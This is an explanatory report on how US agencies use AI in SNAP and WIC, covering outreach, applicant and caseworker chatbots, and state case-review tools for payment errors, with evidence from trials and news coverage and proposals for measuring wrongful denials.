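WIC is a good candidate for matching because states already have contact details for many eligible families who don't receive it. USDA estimates that only 57.6% of SNAP participants who qualify for WIC receive it. The estimate for Medicaid participants is lower, at 32.0%, but that is hard to reconcile with the rate of 56.1% for everyone eligible, because eligible people outside Medicaid would have to join WIC at an extremely high rate.

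A match shows only that someone is probably eligible. The income on file may be out of date, and programs define households differently. Matching also misses people who are not in any program, and they may need the most help.

The agency then sends a letter or text message. AI can draft or translate it, or predict who is likely to miss a deadline. People who lost SNAP at renewal gave reasons that included too little time after the notice (40%) and no notice at all (32%), according to *SNAP Experiences Summary* (2025). Earlier reminders might help the first group. Agencies may need to contact the second group another way, since rewording a letter doesn't help if it goes to an old address. The same summary describes research in which about one in five households that dropped out and later returned had changed address.

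The best evidence on outreach is a randomized trial with 30,000 older people who were probably eligible for SNAP but not enrolled. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-up and Targeting*, compared three groups over nine months:

| Group | Enrolled in SNAP |
|---|---|
| No outreach | 6% |
| Told they were probably eligible | 11% |
| Told this and offered help with applying | 18% |

Staff at Benefits Data Trust, a nonprofit, provided the help by filling out applications with callers. People who enrolled through the outreach qualified for an average of $1,300 a year in benefits, according to Benefits Data Trust's *SNAP Take-up and Targeting*. For every 1,000 people offered both information and help, about 120 more enrolled than without outreach, and together those 120 qualified for roughly $156,000 a year.

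An automated message is similar to what the information-only group received, so it is more reasonable to hope for about that group's 11% enrollment than the 18% among people who got personal help. A chatbot that completes the application with someone might do better, but the trial can't show whether it would work as well as a person on the phone. Even with personal help, 82% had not enrolled after nine months.

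Finkelstein and Notowidigdo also found that people who responded to the outreach received lower benefits and were less sick than the average person who enrolled without it. They suggest that needier people face greater obstacles to enrolling. If an agency uses AI to choose whom to contact, a model trained to predict who will respond could direct outreach even further toward people who need it less. The agency could instead rank people by the benefit they are probably missing and save phone calls for those who don't answer messages.

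### Forms, documents and interviews

A form-filling tool copies information from existing records into an application for the applicant to check and sign. It saves typing, but it can copy an old wage or list a child who has moved out. Applicants may not notice, especially if they assume the state's information is right. A wage that is too high can lead to a denial, while one that is too low can leave the family with an overpayment to repay. A safer form would show the source and date of each entry and ask the applicant to confirm anything that affects eligibility.

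Software can check an applicant's documents before she submits her application. When she photographs a pay stub, the software warns her if the image is blurred, a page is missing or the document is the wrong kind. It may also extract her employer's name and her income. The warning could prevent some procedural denials, because she can take another photo immediately instead of waiting for a letter. But if the software rejects a valid document, such as an employer's handwritten letter, she may give up. HHS presumes that using AI to check applications for completeness affects people's rights, even when the purpose is to help them.

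The Tiger Team on AI & Medicaid's *Use Case Best Practice Guide*, written for developers and the agencies that use their tools, recommends human review whenever an automated document check fails. It also suggests tools that predict which applications will fail verification and request the missing proof in advance. If these tools request documents the state does not need, they could cause more eligible people to drop out.

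Removing an obstacle to enrollment may help applicants more than guiding them through it. In a field experiment with 65,000 SNAP applicants in Los Angeles, some could start their interview at a time that suited them. *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials* reports that this raised approvals by six percentage points, doubled early approvals, and raised long-term participation by more than two percentage points. The experiment did not involve AI, and workers still conducted the interviews. An agency that can afford only one improvement has better evidence for flexible interviews than for a chatbot.

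### Assistants for applicants

A multilingual assistant lets applicants ask questions in their own words and answers in their language, by text or voice. A study described by Rutgers University found that SNAP websites rarely offer chatbots or help in Spanish. The study calls for chatbots that work equally well across languages. An agency can check this by asking a chatbot the same questions in English and Spanish, with identical income and household details, and comparing the answers.

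Some assistants are deliberately limited in what they do. During the pandemic, the nonprofit Code for America added a chatbot to GetCalFresh, its website for SNAP applications in California. According to Code for America's *Human-Centered, Machine-Assisted*, the chatbot handled common, simple questions and directed people to other resources. This narrow role limits what the chatbot can get wrong, but people with complicated cases still have to find help elsewhere.

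Writing in plain language is another difficulty. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot built for caseworkers wrote at a 10th- to 12th-grade reading level, which was easier than the college-level policy manuals it drew on but harder than the recommended 8th-grade level. Caseworkers improved its translations by adapting the language and cultural references for their clients. Someone using a similar tool alone would not have that help.

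There is still little research on what applicants want. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) describes interviews with ten people about a prototype SNAP chatbot. All ten had been rejected for benefits at least once. The researchers recruited them from an online forum, and nine had at least a bachelor's degree, so they probably found the chatbot easier to use than many applicants would. APHSA held focus groups with 13 current or recent SNAP recipients, who generally thought a chatbot could help with straightforward cases but doubted it could handle complicated ones. Participants in one group thought a chatbot might treat them with more dignity than a worker. Even so, participants wanted an alternative to AI and a clear way to opt out.

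### Tools that help navigators find rules

Navigators and caseworkers at nonprofits help people apply for many programs, so they can't know every rule. An AI tool for them typically searches approved policy documents, passes the relevant text to a language model and displays an answer with links to the sources. It can find an outdated rule, miss an exception, or find the right passage but misstate it.

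In an early test by Nava PBC, a company that builds digital services for governments, a model broke a navigator's question into simpler ones, searched a database of program rules and wrote an answer. The answers' accuracy was "highly variable", so the team had the model summarize the rules it found instead.

Nava later built the chatbot that Gosciak and colleagues based their trial on, which they ran with Los Angeles caseworkers. The researchers drew the trial's questions from a set of 770 that they wrote with GPT-4's help, and two experts confirmed each answer. Gosciak and colleagues report that Nava's actual chatbot answered 85% of the trial's questions correctly. Its estimated accuracy on the individual 45-question tests was 76% to 82%.

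At those scores, the chatbot got between about one in seven and one in four questions wrong. The multiple-choice questions were hard, but they included all the facts the chatbot needed. In a real conversation, someone has to know which facts to ask for. For example, a client who wants to deduct the cost of traveling to a doctor may qualify if she is 70 but not if she is 40 and has no disability. A chatbot that hasn't been given her age can accurately describe a rule that doesn't apply to her.

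In the trial, caseworkers who saw suggestions from chatbots that were 80% to 93% accurate scored 24 percentage points higher than the control group. Their median time per question was only a second shorter. They also reported slightly less mental effort, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Nava also ran a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers from six Los Angeles organizations. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, averaging 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week. Use declined over time, and the results were inconclusive on whether the chatbot made caseworkers' jobs easier. Nava found that some navigators checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot the chatbot existed. Others wanted information on local shelters, which it lacked, or worried that its rules were out of date. Such problems are common with new software, and a more accurate model would solve few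 of them.

### Whether AI has raised enrollment

Neither the trial nor the pilot shows that the chatbot has increased enrollment. The trial measured answers to hypothetical questions, and the outcomes that Chen and colleagues list for the pilot do not include enrollment. Nava says its work addresses a gap of more than $228 billion a year in unclaimed benefits, but that figure does not measure what the chatbot has achieved. The company's form-filling and document-checking tools were still in pilots in December 2025.

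Better answers could lead to more approvals. A navigator who knows that a client can deduct medical costs may encourage her to apply and help her claim the right amount. But for that to happen, the navigator has to use the tool, the answer has to change the advice, and the client still has to complete the interview and send her documents. A 24-point improvement on a test could therefore produce a much smaller gain in enrollment.

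Testing this would require many more people than the pilot had. Suppose half of applicants normally win approval. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about

$$n = \frac{16 \times p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

people in each group, where $p$ is the normal approval rate and $d$ is the improvement the researchers want to be able to detect. With $p = 0.5$, detecting a gain of six percentage points takes about 1,100 applicants per group. Detecting a gain of two points takes about 10,000. The numbers would be larger if researchers assigned the tool to caseworkers instead of individual applicants, because people helped by the same caseworker tend to have similar results.

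A large state could run such a trial in a few months using records it already keeps. The trial should count approvals and check whether people are still enrolled after their first renewal. It should also measure time saved, but that time helps applicants only if the agency uses it to serve them. Managers could instead cut staff, as some of APHSA's focus group participants feared.

### When the software should hand over to a person

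Even when an AI assistant works well, staff still need to handle cases that don't fit the usual pattern, such as those of parents who share custody or workers whose income changes every week. The Tiger Team guide recommends that software pass a case to staff when its confidence is low, along with the full conversation so the applicant doesn't have to repeat it. It also recommends letting people opt out of AI without penalty and telling them how long they may have to wait for a person.

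A confidence threshold catches an error only when the software's confidence is low, and a model that has found an outdated rule may give a wrong answer with high confidence. Applicants also need to be able to ask for a person, even when the software would not transfer them itself. In Arizona, where applicants could not reach a worker at all, a transfer button would only have moved them to another queue.

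Staff also have to correct wrong advice that people have already received. If a navigator finds that an AI assistant has been using last year's income limit, fixing the software helps only people who ask later. To help earlier users, the agency needs a record of what the assistant told them and their contact details, if they agreed to share them. Staff will still miss some errors, because caseworkers often accept wrong suggestions from chatbots.

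### When a chatbot discourages an eligible person

Suppose a 67-year-old woman asks a chatbot whether she should apply for SNAP. The chatbot compares her pension with the general income limit and says her income is too high, so she closes the page. It did not ask about her medical costs, which might have lowered her countable income enough for her to qualify.

If a chatbot tells someone she is ineligible and she never applies, almost none of the protections for applicants can help her. The state has no deadline to meet, no worker reviews the chatbot's answer, and she has nothing to appeal. USDA's advice that a person should approve adverse decisions probably doesn't apply either, since the state has not made a decision. The Tiger Team guide rules out an "autonomous eligibility denial without review", but a chatbot's answer is not formally a denial, even if it has the same effect.

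The error would not appear in the SNAP error rate, the main federal measure of the program's accuracy. CBPP notes that this rate leaves out wrongful denials, and the separate federal checks on denied cases cannot include someone who never applied. If she learns of the error six months later, she can still apply, but SNAP generally pays benefits only from the date of application.

A small error rate could cancel out a lot of outreach. If 10,000 eligible people consult a chatbot that wrongly discourages 2% of them, and half of those give up, 100 people go without benefits. In the Finkelstein and Notowidigdo trial, information alone led to about 50 extra enrollments for every 1,000 people contacted, so the agency would have to contact about 2,000 people to make up the loss.

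The simplest precaution is to let a chatbot encourage people to apply but not tell them they are ineligible. If someone seems to earn too much, it could show the income limit it used, list expenses that might change the result, and offer to have a navigator check it. Some ineligible people will then apply, and workers will spend time on their cases while others wait. But an ineligible applicant mainly loses a few hours, while an eligible person who doesn't apply can lose months of food assistance. The extra applications are a serious problem only where the agency already has a large backlog, which makes the navigator's check more important there.

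Agencies also have to look for these errors deliberately. They can test the chatbot on invented applicants, including some with unusual deductions or household arrangements, after experts have determined whether each one is eligible. *Due Process on Hold* cites a similar audit by researchers of online eligibility calculators, which are simpler tools. Agencies should repeat the tests whenever the rules or the software change, and in every language the chatbot offers. They could also ask users for permission to follow up, then have a navigator screen a random sample of those the chatbot discouraged. If ten out of 200 are eligible, the agency has found a 5% error rate in that sample, which appeals would not have revealed.

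## Using AI to find payment errors in SNAP

States are also buying AI tools that look for mistakes in SNAP cases. Their main reason is H.R. 1, which will make most states pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment error rate is too high. A tool that finds a mistake early can spare a family a debt. It can also prompt a worker to demand documents that an eligible family can't produce. The state's error rate may fall in both cases.

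### What the payment error rate counts

The rate is a share of the money a state pays out:

$$\text{payment error rate} = \frac{\text{overpayments} + \text{underpayments}}{\text{total benefits issued}}$$

Overpayments and underpayments are added together, so if one household gets \$70 too much and another gets \$70 too little, the state has \$140 in errors. *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) gives the tolerance for small mistakes as \$58 for fiscal year 2026. Reviewers therefore ignore a \$40 mistake but count all of a \$70 one. In some cases a procedural mistake makes a family's entire benefit count as an error, even though the family qualified.

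States estimate the payment error rate from a sample of active cases. Reviewers interview the household again and spend more time on the case than the original worker did. USDA then rechecks some of their reviews. In fiscal year 2023, reviewers examined 45,467 cases from a caseload of 22.2 million households.

USDA (2026) put the national payment error rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62%, or \$10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments. USDA (2025) said the previous year's rate was "not a measure of program fraud". Most errors have more ordinary causes. In The Nevada Independent's *Despite low error rate, Nevada may still need to pay millions*, state official Kelly Cantrelle lists the most common causes in Nevada as unverified housing costs, income that changes between renewals, and caseworkers' clerical mistakes.

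The rate leaves out wrongful denials. States check denied cases separately, but those checks do not affect the cost share in H.R. 1.

### What a high rate will cost a state

The charges begin on 1 October 2027, unless Congress adopts the two-year delay in the negotiated farm bill. Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026) sorts the states by their 2025 rates:

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs | States in this range |
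|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | None | 9 |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% to 13.32% | 15% | 13 |
| Above 13.32% | None at first, then 15% | 6 and the District of Columbia |

The last row describes a temporary exemption. Under it, a state with a rate of 13.4% may pay nothing for a year or two, while a state with a rate of 13.2% pays the maximum.

The state pays its share on all the benefits it issues, not just on the erroneous ones. For a state that issues \$2 billion a year, the bill can therefore exceed the errors:

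| Payment error rate | Benefits paid in error | State's annual bill |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | \$118 million | Nothing |
| 8.1% | \$162 million | \$200 million |
| 10.6% | \$212 million | \$300 million |

If the same state were at exactly 6.0%, correcting \$2 million in errors would lower its rate to 5.9% and save it \$100 million. A \$1 million tool would therefore look cheap even if it probably wouldn't work. Nebraska is just below the threshold, and an increase of one-tenth of a percentage point would put it among the states that have to pay, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*.

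Chance can also move a state across a threshold. Bauer and Schanzenbach calculate an average standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for a measured rate of 5.9% is roughly 3.7% to 8.1%. The first two rows of the example could be the same state, equally well run, with two different samples. By the usual formula, a rate has to change by about three percentage points from one year to the next before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so a single year's rate will rarely show whether a new tool worked.

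The timing of the charges explains some of the rush. A state can choose whether its 2025 or 2026 error rate sets its charge for the first year, and each later year's charge depends on the rate from three years earlier. APHSA (2026) notes that the 2025 rates mostly reflect how states operated before H.R. 1. Fiscal year 2026 ended in September, so a tool introduced now will first affect the charge for 2030.

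### Two ways to lower the rate

Suppose a small county pays 1,000 households \$200 a month each, and \$16,200 of the \$200,000 total is in error, a rate of 8.1%. Fifty of the households have irregular earnings and qualify for only \$100 a month, so each is overpaid by \$100.

If the county corrects the 50 households' benefits, errors fall to \$11,200 out of \$195,000, or 5.7%. If all 50 households instead lose their benefits over missing paperwork, errors fall to \$11,200 out of \$190,000, or 5.9%. A state with either error rate would owe nothing. Denials lower the error rate almost as much as corrections do, and a correction requires the worker to find out what each household really earns.

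### How a case-review tool works

1. **Data.** The software reads the case file, which may include the application, scanned documents and wage records.
2. **Scoring.** Hand-written rules look for contradictions, such as rent that exceeds reported income. A machine-learning model may also estimate the chance of an error.
3. **Ranking.** The agency decides which cases staff should examine first.
4. **Investigation.** A worker compares the records and may ask the household, an employer or a landlord for proof.
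5. **Outcome.** The worker leaves the benefit alone, corrects it, holds the case until documents arrive, or denies or ends benefits.

How an agency ranks cases for review is a policy choice. If an agency multiplies the chance of an error by the money at stake, a 20% chance of a \$300 error (\$60) ranks above a 50% chance of an \$80 error (\$40). Michigan finds the most errors in households of one or two people but the largest errors in bigger households, so ranking by dollars puts more scrutiny on bigger households.

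False flags can outnumber true ones even when a tool is fairly accurate. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 applications contain an error. A tool that flags 80% of the applications with errors and 10% of the correct ones produces 800 true flags and 900 false flags. The problem is worse for fraud, which is much rarer. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, told States Newsroom that developers have too few real examples of fraud to build reliable detection tools.

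### What four states have bought

Much of the recent coverage draws on Rebecca Plevin's investigation for Proof News, *As Trump Overhauls Food Stamps, States Turn to AI for Help* (November 2026). Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026), a radio episode about her reporting, calls the AI systems "untested".

Michigan reviews cases before it pays benefits. Its Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA) combines AI with rules-based indicators, according to Blake. MiCARA runs on Vertex AI, a Google platform that hosts both generative and other machine-learning models, so knowing the platform is not enough to tell which kind MiCARA uses. In March 2026 David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, told state senators that the department had done 17,500 of these reviews in three months.

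Accounts differ on how many reviews produced the \$150,000 in potential errors. Blake reports that it came from the 17,500 reviews, or under \$9 a review. In Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), Knezek attributes it to about 1,500 case reads, or roughly \$100 each. Both could be true if MiCARA found something in only those 1,500 cases.

Nationally, \$10.1 billion in errors across about 22 million households comes to roughly \$38 per household per month. If MiCARA finds only \$9 in an average case, it probably misses most of the errors, but if it finds \$100 in the cases it selects, it may be good at choosing them. Either way, these are potential errors, and Knezek did not say how many a worker confirmed.

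Nevada gives people who already receive benefits monthly risk scores based on the likelihood of an error and the dollars involved. In January 2026, the state approved a \$2.1 million contract for two tools, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will pay $19M more for SNAP this year*. One, made by the analytics company SAS, assigns the scores and flags anomalies in reported rent and income. The other tracks earnings and working hours.

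SAS says Nevada's caseworkers identified \$130,000 in monthly overpayments during the first two months. Those overpayments would total about \$1.6 million if they had otherwise continued for a year. Nevada issues roughly \$1 billion in benefits a year, so correcting them would lower its error rate by about 0.16 percentage points. That would help a state whose 2025 rate was 6.22% and whose bill at that rate would be about \$44 million a year. But the figure comes from the vendor and covers only two months. After the tools launched in March and April, Cantrelle said that "we haven't seen the fruits of those labors yet".

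Even if Nevada's rate falls, the software may not be the reason. Since June 2025 the state has required a lease, mortgage statement or utility bill for housing costs that it used to accept on the applicant's word. It has also added interviews and now has supervisors review cases before approval instead of after.

West Virginia spent nearly \$900,000 on the same SAS product and expects it to be fully operational by early 2027. Florida has budgeted \$4 million for a vendor that uses machine learning. Garcia's *Florida may hire an AI vendor* found that the five-sentence budget provision does not make clear whether the software would only flag cases or could also decide them. Florida's error rate was just over 15% in 2024, and the state could face a bill of nearly \$1 billion. In the same budget, legislators left out almost \$50 million that the agency had requested to modernize its aging eligibility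 system. If the old system causes many of the errors, replacing it would help more than using a tool to find them afterward.

In August, seven Democratic members of Congress questioned Florida's spending on "relatively unproven" technology and wanted to know how the state planned to use it (Sexton, 2026, *Florida Dems press DeSantis administration for details about AI contract for SNAP*).

### What the states have not published

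None of the four states appears to have published a false-flag rate, meaning the share of flagged cases in which a worker finds nothing wrong. Without that rate, nobody outside the agency can tell whether MiCARA's 17,500 reviews mostly caught mistakes or mostly created needless work for staff and applicants.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan's records request, *Michigan’s Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), lists much of the other information missing in Michigan. It asks for test results from before the launch, the criteria for flagging a case, and the tool's accuracy for applicants with limited English or incomplete documents. It also asks whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output, and how many reviewed applications ended in approval, denial or a changed benefit. The ACLU could not determine whether Michigan had obtained the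 approval FNS requires for such tools.

Applicants learn little about MiCARA either. Michigan says it tells them that it may verify their information through "data matching and review processes". That phrase describes a practice much older than AI, so a family whose application stalls could not tell from it that software had flagged the case.

Nevada says its system has not caused any wrongful denials or delays. The state could know this only by rechecking flagged cases that ended in a denial, and it does not appear to have published such a check.

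### Whether a person still decides

Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say their tools assist caseworkers and do not replace them. A Michigan spokesperson told Proof News that "the eligibility specialist, not the technology, remains responsible for every eligibility decision". The specialist probably does sign each decision, as SNAP's staffing law requires, but the tool could still change who gets benefits.

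A woman who cleans houses for cash and delivers meals through an app might report \$900 a month in earnings. The software flags her case because her delivery income doesn't match the wage records. A worker asks for proof of all her earnings over three months, but her cleaning clients don't give receipts. The deadline passes, and the worker denies the application for missing verification. A person made every decision, and in the file the denial looks like any other procedural denial. Without the flag, the worker might have accepted her statement or called one of her clients.

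In the earlier example, the tool flagged 900 correct applications. If workers demand documents in all 900 cases and 15% of the households fail to provide them, 135 eligible households lose benefits, even though the software never denied anyone. None of these 135 cases counts as a payment error. Other households get their benefits late because the worker is waiting for a document, such as a letter from a landlord.

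The cost penalty adds pressure when the worker judges the evidence. If she accepts the woman's estimate and it is wrong, a reviewer may later count the mistake against the state, but a wrongful denial cannot raise the payment error rate. A manager can lead her to deny doubtful cases without ordering it, just by telling staff to get more proof.

Nevada has already changed its practice in this way, largely without AI. Cantrelle said the state used to take "calculated risks" by trusting people about their housing costs so that families got benefits faster, knowing this would cause some errors. "We're not in that world anymore," she said. Shane Piccinini, a food bank official there, warned that the new demands would be hard on the many residents who do contract or gig work and have little proof of it.

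State legislatures are moving in the same direction. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Are Rushing to Respond As Congress’ SNAP Cost Shift Approaches* counts roughly 100 bills in 35 states that responded to the law's SNAP changes in 2026. In nine states, lawmakers proposed requiring all US citizens who apply to document their citizenship. The center, which opposes the cuts, says many of the bills would make it harder for eligible families to get help, often without evidence that they would reduce errors.

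Nobody appears to have documented a household that lost SNAP because of one of these tools, but this is only weak reassurance because households usually can't tell that a tool flagged their case, and the states have not released the outcomes. Michigan has more reason than most states to look for such cases, because its unemployment agency's MiDAS software turned data discrepancies into fraud findings. Knezek told senators that the new tool could target the cases "most likely for fraud", although the error rate it is meant to lower does not measure fraud. A worker who hears that a flag means possible fraud may treat an ordinary mistake too suspiciously.

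### The case for catching errors early

Without an early flag, many families later have to repay benefits. If a worker enters a wage wrongly and the family gets \$100 a month too much, it owes \$600 after six months, although it did nothing wrong. If MiCARA catches the mistake before the first payment, the family owes nothing.

Early review can also help families who would otherwise be underpaid. States must reimburse the underpayments they find, according to Fox 5 New York's *USDA*, a news story on the 2025 rates, but an early check gets the money to the family when it is due. Comparing a lease with the case file, for example, may show that the worker left out the rent deduction, and software can make that comparison. The state has a reason to fix this too, because a \$70 underpayment raises the error rate as much as a \$70 overpayment. SAS says its product will help families get the full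 amount they qualify for. But the only savings it has reported from Nevada come from overpayments, and the Michigan total does not separate overpayments from underpayments. The argument for early review is sound, but neither state has shown that its tool finds underpayments.

Lower error rates may also help keep states in SNAP, since they don't have to take part. The Congressional Budget Office has warned that the cost shift could lead some to leave, and Alabama has said publicly that it might. Lenient verification would not help families in a state that dropped the program.

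Some uses of AI prevent errors without ranking households by risk. In StateScoop's *States are trying to reduce SNAP error rates*, Rebecca Piazza of Code for America recommends document checks and pay stub scanning, and suggests using AI to combine duplicate applications from the same person. A document check can also be wrong, but it shows the applicant what to fix, while someone flagged by a risk score may have to answer questions about a problem that doesn't exist.

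### Measuring whether a tool corrects errors or removes people

The payment error rate cannot distinguish a tool that corrects benefits from one that drives eligible people away. Other measures can:

| Measure | If the tool mainly corrects errors | If it drives eligible people away |
|---|---|---|
| Payment error rate | Falls | Falls |
| Confirmed underpayments | Workers find and repay them | Workers rarely find any |
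| Time to approve falsely flagged cases | Close to normal | Longer |
| Procedural denials after a flag | No higher than in similar cases without one | Higher |
| Wrong denials in a rechecked sample | No increase | Increase |
| People who reapply soon after a denial and qualify | No increase | Increase |

An agency should also report the rate of false flags by language, household size and type of work. An overall rate of 20% could hide a rate of 60% among people with irregular earnings.

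Code for America's chief executive, Amanda Renteria, told Axios that states should try such tools in small counties first and watch for sharp drops in eligibility. That would catch a major failure, but counties differ and SNAP enrollment is already falling for other reasons, so a randomized comparison would be more informative. The software could score every case but show workers only a random half of its flags. The two groups of flagged cases would contain the same kinds of households, so any difference in denials or delays would come from showing the flag.

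This would not take long in a state the size of Michigan. If 15% of such cases normally end in a procedural denial, detecting an increase to 20% requires about 800 cases in each group, by the usual rule of thumb. If MiCARA flags one case in ten, 17,500 reviews would supply enough cases in three months.

One objection is that the state would knowingly leave some errors in place while its own money is at stake. It could limit the harm by having a separate team review the hidden flags a month later, correct the benefits and pay back anyone who received too little. The state would also have to forgive any overpayments it allowed for the test, if federal rules permit that.

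Florida's legislature has already ordered the agency to report every month on the error rate and the main causes of mistakes. As a simpler first step, the legislature could add false flags and wrongful denials to those reports before the vendor's software goes into use.
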